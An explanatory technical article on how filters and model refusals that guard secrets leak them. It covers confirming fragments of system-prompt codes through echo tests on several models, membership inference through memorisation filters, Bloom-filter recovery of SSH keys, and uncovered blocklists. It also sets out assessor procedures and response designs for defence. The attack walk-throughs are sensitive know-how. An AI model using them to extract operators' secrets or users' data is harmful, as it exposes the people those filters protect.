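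A program can also leak fragments of a secret when its only visible answer is yes or no. Blackwell and colleagues describe a password checker that compares two strings letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, so it runs slightly longer for each correct letter. Anyone who can measure that difference needs at most 9 × 26 = 234 guesses to find a nine-letter password, instead of 26<sup>9</sup>, or about 5.4 trillion. In a chatbot, variation in the time the model takes to write would probably hide such a small difference, but someone running code on the same machine might get a cleaner measurement.

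A well-known attack on computer memory shows how large the saving can be. A stack canary is a random value that a program keeps in memory just before the address it will return to when a function ends. An attacker may try to take control of the program by sending so much data that it overwrites this address. The data has to overwrite the canary first, and if this changes the canary's value, the program crashes before it uses the false address. Guessing a whole 64-bit canary could take 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

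Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, explain how an attacker gets round this by overwriting only the first byte. The program crashes if the byte is wrong and keeps running if it is right, so she knows when to move on to the next. Each byte has 256 possible values, so all eight take at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. At the thousand attempts per second that Ochoa and colleagues assume for a fast attacker, she would need about two seconds, while trying every possible canary would take 585 million years.

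The attack works because the program keeps the same canary after each crash. If it chose a new one every time, the bytes the attacker had already found would be useless. A code that stays in a system prompt for months also lets her build on earlier results.

### Estimating the danger

So far, we have assumed that a match always produces a blank reply and a miss never does. Real services are noisier, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and connections fail. Suppose the user sees a blank reply with probability *a* after a match and probability *b* after a miss, with *a* at least as large as *b*. One check then raises her chance of naming a uniformly random secret from 1/*N* to (1 + *a* − *b*)/*N*. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, this gives the 2/*N* of a perfect check. When *a* and *b* are equal, she learns nothing from blank replies.

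This agrees with the formula for maximal leakage in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (Wu, Wagner and Suh, 2020), which comes to log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *a* − *b*) bits here. Maximal leakage gives the largest factor by which a side channel can improve an attacker's chance of guessing, and the operator can calculate it without knowing how likely each secret is. In tests on message decryption times, Wu and colleagues found that measures based on Shannon entropy typically understated the attacker's gain.

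Noise can make the gap between the measures especially wide. If two candidates remain and a reply points to the right one 60% of the time, the Shannon leak is only 0.03 bits, but the attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 60%. If the errors are independent, repeating the check makes her more certain. Noise therefore raises the number of replies she needs, but as long as *a* and *b* differ, it does not hide the secret permanently.

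An operator can estimate the danger for a particular service by multiplying the number of replies an attacker could obtain by the number of candidates that fit in each. For example, a thousand replies of 200 candidates each would test 200,000 strings. That would give the attacker about a 3.5 in a million chance of finding a random six-character code, and about a one in a billion chance of finding an eight-character code. But 200,000 is twenty times the number of four-digit PINs, and it would cover most of the three-character strings she would need to test if the filter reacted to fragments. If she had narrowed the secret to 64 candidates, she could test them all, however long the secret was. Making a secret longer therefore protects it only if the attacker knows little about it and the filter doesn't react to fragments.

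## Testing a model that recognises its own secret

A model can confirm a guess even when no filter checks its replies. A model told to protect a code may refuse to copy a user's text because the text contains part of that code, yet copy similar text that doesn't. The refusal confirms the guess, as a blank reply would. Unlike an exact-match filter, which reacts every time, a model may react only some of the time, so an attacker or a tester learns very little from a single attempt.

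### An echo test on three models

Serpa and colleagues found this leak during their audit of 363 models. The models were told never to reveal the 16-character code and not to confirm guesses about it. These instructions can conflict when a user supplies part of the code. A model that refuses to copy only that part avoids revealing it but confirms the user's guess.

The researchers asked Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro to copy a list of random three-character strings. In a second condition, they added the first three characters of the code, Hpw, to the list, and in a third they added the same letters in lower case. They ran 20 trials per condition, then repeated the test on two other models. The table shows how many of the 20 requests each model refused in each condition.

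| Model | Random strings only | With Hpw | With hpw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software that passed messages between the researchers and the models removed only the complete code from replies. It could not have reacted to three characters, so the refusals must have come from the models.

MiMo's replies sometimes included a reason. Of the four that Serpa and colleagues published, one refused the whole list because it seemed to include a fragment of the protected code. Two copied the 25 random strings but left out the last item, and one of these explained that the item "happens to overlap with information I've been asked to keep confidential". The fourth copied everything and added that it would not comment on any guesses. Leaving out one item gives away the most, because it shows the user which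 string is right. DeepSeek never mentioned a secret, so a user would have to notice the pattern of refusals.

MiMo never printed the full code during the audit, even though the researchers tried to extract it in a separate session. A model that resists extraction can therefore still confirm a fragment of its secret.

### What 20 trials can establish

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. MiMo refused 8 of 40 requests, and all 8 were among the 20 that contained Hpw. If the fragment made no difference, the probability of this would be the number of ways to pick 8 trials from those 20, divided by the number of ways to pick 8 from all 40:

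125,970 / 76,904,685 = 0.0016.

Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives *p* = 0.003. DeepSeek's 10 refusals against 0 give *p* = 0.0004. Chance alone would rarely produce either result.

The lower-case results are less clear. MiMo's 3 refusals against 0 (*p* = 0.23) do not show that it reacted to hpw at all. Serpa and colleagues call the behaviour case-sensitive. DeepSeek's 10 refusals against 0 support this, but MiMo's 8 against 3 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16).

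Gemini's zeros do not prove that it is safe. A model that refused 14% of the time would still get through 20 trials without a refusal about 5% of the time. In general, if *n* trials produce no refusals, the highest refusal rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The standard textbook interval adds a margin on either side of the observed rate, but that margin is zero when the observed rate is zero, so the interval is no use here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. With either, the upper limit for 0 refusals in 20 is about 16%, slightly higher than 14% because these intervals allow for error in both directions.

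The echo test also had design weaknesses. The control list was one string shorter than the others because the researchers did not add a random string in place of the fragment. For DeepSeek, the lower-case condition makes up for this, since that list had the same length and letters and drew no refusals. For MiMo, the best evidence that the fragment caused the refusals is that some replies included that explanation. Serpa and colleagues do not state whether they counted a reply that left out one string as a refusal. They also noticed the pattern in MiMo before they measured it, so if their 20 trials include the early ones, MiMo's result may look stronger than it is. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because they chose that model afterwards as a comparison.

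They tested one secret and one fragment, and did not try to recover the whole code. An attacker who can confirm fragments could in principle assemble a code piece by piece, but nobody has shown that these models react to characters from the middle of a code. The system prompt also didn't say what the code was for. A model might guard a string more closely, and so react to it more often, if the prompt called it a database password.

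### Avoiding a word can give it away

A model's efforts to avoid a secret can also show up in ordinary writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked each to write short stories. None of the stories contained the word. When they told the models only not to mention the word or hint at it, a model that read the stories named the exact word within 20 guesses in 45 of 210 trials. When they told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the word, the guesser succeeded in only 2 of 210.

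The stronger instruction nearly stopped extraction, but it still let a reader check a guess. In another test, the reader saw two stories with different secrets and had to match a given word to one of them. With the stronger instruction, the reader picked the wrong story significantly more often than chance for six of the seven models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had to hide the word "patience" and wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. A reader looking for patience would choose the other story. Anyone who knew this could reverse the reader's answers and be right 75% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 91% for GPT-5.4.

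The 420 comparisons per model all pair up the same 15 words, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 420 independent comparisons. The effect also depended on the task. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

An echo test should likewise look for differences in both directions, because a model that refused less often when a list contained its secret would also confirm guesses.

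### How an attacker can use an unreliable signal

A model that refuses only some of the time is a noisy oracle. Suppose MiMo's true refusal rate is 40% for lists that contain the fragment and zero for all other lists. One refusal then confirms that the fragment is on the list, while a plain copy is only weak evidence against it. An attacker who gave a fragment a 50% chance of being right should lower that estimate to 37.5% after one plain copy and to about 4% after six.

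Now suppose the model also refuses 10% of lists without the fragment. A refusal is four times as likely when the list contains the fragment, so each refusal multiplies the odds by four. If the attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right, one refusal raises it to 80% and a second to 94%. If she had picked the fragment from 1,000 equally likely ones, the first refusal would raise her chance only from 0.1% to 0.4%. As with a noisy filter, she could make up for this by repeating the request.

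### A procedure for an assessor

The fairest control, as with a filter, is to use two copies of the service that differ only in their secrets. The assessor sends both copies the same list of strings, with the first copy's secret, or a fragment of it, at a random position. Because both copies receive the same message, its length and the look of the string cannot explain a difference in their replies.

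Each pair of trials should use a new random secret of the same kind as the real one, and the test prompt should describe it the way the live prompt does. Twenty trials with a single secret may show only how the model treats that string. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, precision depended on the number of different requests, not on how often the researcher repeated each one. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual confidence intervals were unreliable for small sets of related questions, even with the standard correction for grouping.

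Every trial also needs a fresh conversation, because earlier messages affect later refusals. In the door-in-the-face study, asking a harmless question first made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. An earlier refusal could raise or lower compliance. After refusing a larger version of the same request, Claude Opus 5 complied 66% of the time instead of 29%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25% to 2%. Those requests were for negative opinions about institutions, so the size of the effect may differ for copying. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, once one of the company's filters stops a reply, refusals will continue until the developer resets the conversation.

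The assessor should run the secret and control trials in a random order because providers sometimes change a model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months that found 37 suspected changes. An assessor who ran all the secret trials on Monday and all the controls on Tuesday could mistake an update for a leak.

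Repeated trials are still needed when the model's randomness is turned down. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different decisions under different settings. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, 5% to 12% of decisions changed with the seed, although some of these changes were errors by the AI judge that labelled the replies. The test should use the live service's settings, because an attacker will face the same ones.

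The assessor should also decide in advance what counts as a reaction. For an echo test, a program can check whether the model returned every string, which avoids disputes over what counts as a refusal. Larsen's two AI judges agreed on only 89% of the replies that both had labelled. But the program would miss the MiMo reply that copied the whole list and added a comment about guesses. A second measure could record any comment beyond the list, with the significance threshold for each measure halved from 5% to 2.5% because there are two. An assessor who instead searched the results afterwards for twenty possible differences should expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Failed and incomplete replies should stay in the count, since a match may have caused them.

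### How many trials to run

If a model refuses 40% of requests that contain its secret, the probability that six trials produce no refusal is

0.6<sup>6</sup> = 0.047.

Six trials would therefore miss the leak about 5% of the time. But the 40% is an estimate from MiMo's 20 trials, with a Wilson interval of 22% to 61%. At 22%, six trials would miss the leak about 23% of the time, and the assessor would need 13 trials to bring this below 5%.

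Six trials are usually enough to see a refusal but not to show that the secret caused it. With six secret trials and six controls, and no refusals among the controls, the p-value from Fisher's test falls below 5% only if the model refuses at least five of the six secret trials. At a refusal rate of 40%, this happens about 4% of the time. With 20 trials in each group, five refusals in the secret trials and none in the controls are enough, and the chance of getting at least five at the same refusal rate is 95%.

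False refusals raise these numbers quickly. If the model refuses 10% of harmless lists, six control trials have a 47% chance of including at least one refusal, so a single refusal is weak evidence of a leak. An assessor who already knew the 10% rate could run 20 secret trials and report a leak only if the model refused five or more. This rule would miss a 40% refusal rate about 5% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. Usually the assessor also has to measure the false refusal rate. The next table gives the number of trials each group then needs for a 95% chance of detecting a 40% refusal rate with Fisher's test.

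| Refusals without the secret | Trials in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 10% | about 60 |
| 20% | about 145 |

A weaker leak also takes more trials to find. If the model refused 15% of lists with the secret and none without it, a test with 20 trials in each group would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. MiMo's 3 refusals with the lower-case fragment could well reflect a leak of this size.

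When a test finds no refusals, the assessor should report the highest refusal rate consistent with that result. At 95% confidence, 59 trials without a refusal put this upper bound at 5%, and 299 put it at 1%. How low the bound needs to be depends on how many messages an attacker can send. At a refusal rate of 1%, an attacker would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal, which is easy to automate if the service doesn't limit messages.

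### Telling a filter's block from the model's refusal

Once a test has found a difference, the operator needs to know whether the filter or the model caused it, because changing what the filter returns won't help if the model is refusing on its own. The simplest check is to repeat the test with the filter turned off. Any difference that remains comes from the model.

A test can wrongly credit a filter with refusals that the model wrote. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that screened harmful requests before they reached the model. The filter accounted for none of the refusals when the harmful text was inside an image, which it could not read. It accounted for 41% to 45% when it read disguised requests as an attacker would send them, and for 99% when the researchers showed it the undisguised versions. They counted the filter's blocks by looking for the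 exact message it returned, and used an AI judge to identify the model's own refusals. Searching for similar wording instead would have credited the filter with some of the model's refusals.

In that experiment, a blocked request never reached the model, so each refusal had only one source. An output filter acts after the model has replied, so both can refuse the same request. Suppose a user asks the model to repeat K7M2QX and the model replies that it cannot repeat K7M2QX. The filter finds the code in the refusal and blanks the reply. Someone who saw only the blank would blame the filter, although the model had refused too. The assessor should therefore record the reply before and after filtering.

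Some providers label where a refusal came from. When Anthropic's own filters stop a reply, the response counts as successful but carries the stop reason "refusal", so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it. Requests that fail an input check return error code 400, and the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. These filters enforce the company's policies and do not check for an operator's secret, but they can add false refusals to a test.

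AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes a similar label for filters that operators set up on Amazon's cloud service. When the filter blocks a reply, the stop reason is "guardrail_intervened" and the reply contains a message the operator chose. The stop reason is the same when the filter masks a sensitive value and leaves the rest of the reply readable. To tell the two apart, the assessor has to turn on a detailed log called a trace. The trace includes the values the filter masked, so if the test uses a real secret, the log will contain it and need the same protection as the secret.

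An outsider lacks this access but can still often tell the two apart from signs such as status codes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite a method by Hackett and Garraghan that scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

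## Checking filters that guard training data, blocklists and other users' queries

Some filters guard a hidden collection rather than a single code. The collection may be the text a model was trained on, a list of forbidden names, or a log of other users' queries. An attacker usually wants to know whether it contains one particular item. A visible block can reveal this, just as it can confirm a guessed code, and the person it exposes may never have used the service.

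### How a filter stops a model from copying its training data

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue it. All four produced large portions of copyrighted text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books. Operators therefore have a copyright reason, as well as a privacy one, to block copying.

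The simplest method is to compare the finished reply with the training data and try again if it matches. This works badly when the model assigns a high probability to a memorised passage, because it will keep producing the same text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking each token as the model writes. Before the model adds a token, the system checks whether the sequence of *n* tokens which that token would complete occurs in the training data. If it does, the system sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. This method, called memorisation-free decoding, guarantees that no reply contains an *n*-token sequence from the training data.

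Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be far too slow, so the system uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences the data contains. It starts as a long row of zeros. To store a sequence, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and writes a 1 at every one of those positions. To look up a sequence, the program computes its positions again. If any of them holds a 0, nobody stored that sequence. If all of them hold a 1, the sequence is probably there, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence. With *h* hash functions and *b* bits per stored entry, the chance of such a false match is about

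(1 − e<sup>−*h*/*b*</sup>)<sup>*h*</sup>,

which comes to 0.8% for seven functions and ten bits. A Bloom filter never misses a sequence that it does hold.

Ippolito and colleagues built a filter for the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training set. Storing every sequence of ten tokens would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only sequences that occur more than once, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text.

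The filter stops exact copies but not near ones. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often produced near copies that passed the filter, with a misspelled word or "&" for "and", without any help from the user. They also tested Copilot, a coding assistant with a similar filter. Copilot stopped partway through a well-known function from the video game Quake, but wrote the whole function when the prompt used French variable names.

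### What a blocked continuation reveals

In their 2023 paper on privacy side channels, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter of this kind lets an attacker test whether a sequence is in the training data. If the system emits the sequence, the training data cannot contain it, because the filter would have blocked it. If the system does not emit the sequence, either the filter blocked it or the model generated something else, and the attacker has to rule out the second possibility.

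An attacker can easily check whether a text is in the collection the filter guards if users can switch the filter off. She turns it off, gives the model the beginning of the text and sees whether it writes the rest. If it does, she turns the filter on and repeats the request. The text is in the collection if the continuation changes, and absent if it stays the same. Debenedetti and colleagues treat a changed continuation as certain evidence that the text is there, but that holds only if the model always continues a prompt in the same way and the filter has no false matches. If the model never writes the text even with the filter off, she learns nothing.

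If the filter is permanent, the attacker can't make this comparison. She can instead prompt the model so that it would almost certainly write the text if nothing intervened. Debenedetti and colleagues did this by repeating the text many times in the prompt and leaving the last repetition unfinished. If the ending doesn't appear, the filter has probably blocked it.

An attacker can check for a false match in a Bloom filter by using a passage longer than *n* tokens and testing each of its overlapping *n*-token sequences separately. An unrelated passage would very rarely trigger a false match on all of them. Repeating the same test doesn't help, because the filter gives the same wrong answer every time.

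Membership inference means working out whether a given text is in a hidden collection. Researchers usually study it as a game in which they include a record in the training set with probability one half and the attacker guesses whether it is there. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) distinguishes this from memorisation, where the model reproduces the text, and points out that limiting what an attacker can infer does not stop the model from printing a memorised string. An exact-match filter, by contrast, stops the model from printing the string but makes membership much easier to infer.

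Membership inference against language models is still difficult without a filter. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) attacked models that had received extra training on a smaller dataset. When wrongly flagging 0.1% of records outside that dataset, their method detected 14.0% of the training records, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. With an exact-match filter in place, an attacker could detect nearly all the training records if she already had their text.

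### Dating Copilot's training data

Copilot belongs to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced an option in June 2022 to block suggestions that matched at least 150 characters of public code. Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to estimate when collection of Copilot's training data ended.

They chose tqdm, a popular programming library with a long public record of dated changes. They sampled changes from that record whose code was still in the latest version, and tested whether Copilot would write each piece of code with the filter on. Copilot could write the code from every change made after October 2021. They concluded that data collection had ended that month, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time.

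The results for older code were less consistent. Debenedetti and colleagues report several false positives from before October 2021, presumably changes that the test wrongly placed outside the training data. They did not know how the filter worked and suspected that it also blocked near matches. The estimate therefore relies on the pattern across many changes, which is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

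They also assumed that the filter compared suggestions with the training data. GitHub (2023) later announced an updated filter that compares suggestions with an index of all public code on GitHub. If the version they tested already used such an index, the experiment may have found the date of the index rather than that of the training data. The match with other OpenAI models supports their reading, but the same match would appear if GitHub had built the index and the training set from the same snapshot.

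### How Copilot's filter works now

According to GitHub's settings guide, individual subscribers can still choose whether to allow or block suggestions that match public code, while members of an organisation inherit its choice. In block mode, most Copilot products compare each suggestion and its surrounding code (about 150 characters) with public code, and withhold exact and near matches. The index covers all public repositories on GitHub but no private ones, and GitHub refreshes it every few months, according to its page on code referencing. Matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions.

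Repeating the 2023 experiment today would therefore reveal roughly when GitHub last refreshed its index, and nothing about when Copilot's training data ended.

A match also reveals little beyond what Copilot already discloses. In allow mode, GitHub provides the address of each matching file and any licence it has found. Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, doesn't support block mode. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in a log with a link to the original. Openly reporting matches is reasonable when the collection is public, except that the index can contain code its owner has deleted since the last refresh. A match could then confirm that a file was once public, which matters if the owner removed it because it contained a password.

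GitHub has made the lookup available to other products through Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service. The lookup uses the same index, which contains no private code, so it can't guard a private codebase.

Google's Gemini service has a permanent filter. When it stops a reply, the developer receives the reason "RECITATION", which Google Cloud's *FinishReason* defines as a flag for "unauthorized citations". In a question on Google's developer forum, *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas described being blocked while translating text from their own website. The service listed pages from that site as its sources, which openly confirmed that Google's collection held them. A reply said there was no way to bypass the filter.

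Blocks without a listed source are harder to interpret. In another thread, *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a user found that long runs of repeated sounds such as "na na na" in transcribed audio could trigger the filter. Resending the same prompt sometimes produced a reply that passed the filter. Someone testing whether Google held a particular document would therefore need repeated trials and matched controls, as with a model that only sometimes refuses.

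### Recovering keys the model had never seen

An attacker who can test any possible continuation can also recover a text she doesn't know. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this in a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. They built a Bloom filter from every 20-token sequence in GPT-Neo's training data, then added the contents of 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, which let their holders log in to servers without a password.

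The researchers put the keys only in the filter. GPT-Neo had never trained on them, so no attack on the model alone could have recovered them. Everything the attacker learned about the keys came from the filter, which was meant to protect the data.

Key files begin with a standard line, which gave the attacker a known starting point. She could then try each possible next token and keep those that the model failed to write even when strongly prompted to. The test classified more than 99.9% of tokens correctly. But each step had over 10,000 tokens to test, so even an error rate of 0.1% would have left about ten false candidates alongside the correct one.

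Two refinements made the search practical. The researchers tried the most common tokens first, using frequencies they had counted in 10 terabytes of random data encoded in the same way. They also kept extending each surviving candidate one token at a time. A wrong candidate soon reached a point where no next token triggered the filter, and the search went back to try another.

The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. At one query per second, that would take about four days, so a limit on queries could make the attack impractical. The search succeeded because the filter reacted to each 20-token stretch, which let the attacker confirm the key piece by piece. The attack recovered 90.3% of the keys from the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) and 89.8% from the largest (2.7 billion). Larger models generally memorise more, so a difference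 this small is consistent with the leak coming from the filter rather than from memorisation.

The simulation shows what is possible with a complete, exact and permanent filter, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not extract keys from any live service. The smaller filter that Ippolito and colleagues designed would have reduced the danger. It stores only sequences that occur more than once, so it would leave out a key that appeared in a single file, though not one copied into several files. Operators can avoid the problem by removing keys and passwords from the data before training the model or building the filter.

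### Why differentially private training does not help

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has little effect on what a system produces. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single record. A training method *A* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Smaller values of *ε* (epsilon) give stronger protection, and *δ* (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is to limit how much each record can change the model at every step, and then add random noise.

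This limits membership inference. If *δ* is small enough to ignore and the record is as likely to be in the dataset as not, an attacker will guess correctly with probability at most

e<sup>*ε*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*ε*</sup>),

which is 73% when *ε* is 1.

An operator who trains a model with differential privacy to prevent inference loses the guarantee for the system as a whole by adding a memorisation filter to prevent copying. The guarantee covers only the model, and the filter consults the original data. Suppose *D* contains a certain record and *D*′ does not, and an attacker leads the system to write that record. The record appears almost every time if the filter checks against *D*′, but never if it checks against *D*. The guarantee would require a probability close to 1 to be no larger than e<sup>*ε*</sup> × 0 + *δ*. This is impossible for any *ε* unless *δ* is close to 1, which would give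 no meaningful privacy. The noise added during training makes no difference, because the filter's decision depends entirely on whether that one record is in the data.

Filters that clean the data before training can break the guarantee too. Developers routinely remove duplicates because models memorise repeated text more readily. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a version that deletes every copy of a repeated item. Their attacker, who could add to the training data, planted a copy of a target image with the wrong label. The filter removed both copies if the target was in the data; otherwise the planted copy survived and the model learned the wrong label. By checking for that label, the attacker could identify 98% of the images that had been in the data while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. Without the filter, the best earlier attack they tested identified 6.3%, even with eight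 planted copies.

A further experiment combined duplicate removal with differentially private training. The researchers planted 256 near copies of one image, arranged so that most would survive duplicate removal only if the target was absent. One person's image could then change hundreds of training items, although the privacy guarantee assumed it could change only one. When the guarantee for the training method alone was an *ε* of 1, the true *ε* for the whole system was at least 7.5. That increase raises the upper bound on an attacker's accuracy from 73% to more than 99.9%.

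Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in does more harm in practice. An operator who wants to claim differential privacy has to include every component that touches the data in the privacy calculation. They list this as an open problem, since filters are hard to analyse that way.

### Filters that compare users' queries

Another kind of filter protects a model from attackers who send it long series of similar inputs. To fool an image classifier, for example, an attacker may submit slightly altered versions of one picture until the model mislabels one. Some defences keep a record of recent queries and reject any new query that closely resembles an earlier one. An attacker could evade a separate record for each account by spreading queries over many accounts, so some defences compare queries from all users.

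A rejection can reveal what another user has submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence called Blacklight, which stores a fingerprint of each query and rejects later queries with similar fingerprints. They submitted 1,000 images to stand for other users' queries, then tested those images along with 1,000 new ones. Blacklight rejected all the earlier images and none of the new ones, so an attacker could tell exactly which had been submitted before. Someone with a copy of a private photograph could use this to learn whether its owner had uploaded it. She would get only one reliable test per image, because the defence would record her own upload and could reject the next one for matching it.

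The same problem affects services that identify AI-generated text by storing everything a model writes. Anyone who submits a passage can learn whether the model produced it, perhaps in reply to another person's private question.

Keeping a separate record for each user would close this leak but would let attackers with many accounts through. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not test. The defence would reject a query only when the number of similar earlier queries reached a random threshold *T*, rather than after just one.

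A calculation suggests that this could work if the operator sets it up carefully. Suppose the defence picks *T* at random from 1 to 10 for each image and never changes it. An attacker uploads the image repeatedly until the defence rejects it. The rejection comes on upload *T* + 1 if nobody else has uploaded the image, and on upload *T* if one other person has. Since she does not know *T*, she can rarely tell these cases apart. Starting from even odds, her best strategy would be right 55% of the time, whereas she would always be right if she knew *T*.

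If the defence used the same *T* for every image, she could find it with her own picture and then test other people's images without error. The calculation also assumes only one earlier upload. Several uploads by the same person would make the rejection come even earlier and give her a clearer signal. The defence is meant to stop attackers from sending many similar queries, and a higher threshold also lets them send more before it reacts.

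### Blocklists that users uncovered

In the best-documented case in a consumer product, ChatGPT users noticed in late 2024 that the chatbot could not print the name "David Mayer". According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it would stop partway through its answer, erase the text and show an error message. The error appeared even when 404 Media wrote the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. This suggests that the filter checked the reply, since the prompt did not contain the name in its normal form.

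Users then tried other names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six that produced the error, including those of two law professors, which 404 Media had also tested. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", which it said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The other five names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

The programmer Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps and not OpenAI's developer interface. Users could therefore compare output with and without the block, much as they could with a filter they could switch off. If a name appeared through the developer interface but caused an error in the app, the model could evidently write it and something in the app had stopped it. An operator who wants to hide a blocklist therefore has to consider every product that runs the same model.

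A confirmed name can also reveal something about the person. One of the six was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had wrongly named Hood among those found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Willison observed that many of the blocked people had complained of defamation by ChatGPT. Someone who found another name on the list might reasonably suspect a similar complaint, but the test could confirm only that OpenAI blocked the name, not why. "David Mayer", for example, was on the list by mistake, and OpenAI would not discuss the circumstances, according to the Deccan Herald.

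An earlier blocklist leaked without anyone querying the model. In 2021, Copilot screened both prompts and suggestions against a list of 1,170 banned words. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found the list inside the product, stored as hashes. A hash function scrambles each word into a value that can't simply be reversed, but anyone who has the hashes can hash a likely word and check whether the result is in the list. Dolan-Gavitt's *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021) is an add-on that automates this in a password-guessing program. The banned words included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as slurs.

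Hashing protects a long random key well but does little for a list of ordinary words or names, because an attacker can work through a whole dictionary. She can do this on her own computer, where the operator can't see or limit her guesses. If the blocklist stays on the operator's server, she at least has to send each guess to the service.

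## Choosing what the system returns on a match

An operator can prevent much of this leak by changing what the service returns when its filter finds the secret. Blocking the reply confirms the guess. The operator can instead discard the reply and have the model answer again without the secret, so that a right guess looks the same to the user as a wrong one. The operator can also plant decoys, so that a match no longer identifies a single string.

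### Measuring how far a response falls short

The user should have the same chance of seeing any given response whether or not her guess is right. To measure how close a service comes to this, take one request that contains a guess *g*. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that she observes *y* if *g* is the secret, and *Q*(*y*) the probability if the secret is some other string. An observation includes everything she can notice, such as the wording, the delay and any error code. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

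*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible observations. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no observation in common. It also equals the largest difference that any single sign can show. For example, if blank replies occur with probability *a* after a match and *b* after a miss, *a* − *b* can never exceed *δ*.

The design goal is *δ* = 0 for every guess *g* and every request that contains it. Someone who thinks *g* has an even chance of being the secret then can't judge whether it is any better than by guessing at random. For any *δ*, one request lets her judge correctly with probability at most (1 + *δ*)/2.

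Small distances add up over many requests. If no request has a distance above *δ*, the distance for *n* requests together is at most

1 − (1 − *δ*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *δ* = 0.01, a single request is almost useless to the attacker, but 100 requests could raise the total *δ* to 0.63 and her accuracy to 82%.

### Five responses compared

Suppose again that the secret is K7M2QX and the model copies any text a user asks it to. The user asks it to copy "Ticket K7M2QX is open" and then the same sentence with a wrong code.

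| Response on a match | Right guess | Wrong guess | Does it confirm the guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology | The full sentence | Yes, unless the service refuses both |
| Blank reply | Nothing | The full sentence | Yes |
| Redaction | The sentence with a gap | The full sentence | Yes, and the gap shows which string matched |
| Fixed replacement | A stock sentence or a false code | The full sentence | Yes |
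| Regeneration without the secret | The full sentence | The full sentence | Not by its wording, but a delay or a change of role may |

For this model, refusal, blanking, redaction and fixed replacement all have a distance of 1, the worst possible. The distance may be smaller if the language model itself refuses. In the echo test by Serpa and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused half the lists that contained a fragment of its secret and none of the others, which suggests a distance of about 0.5.

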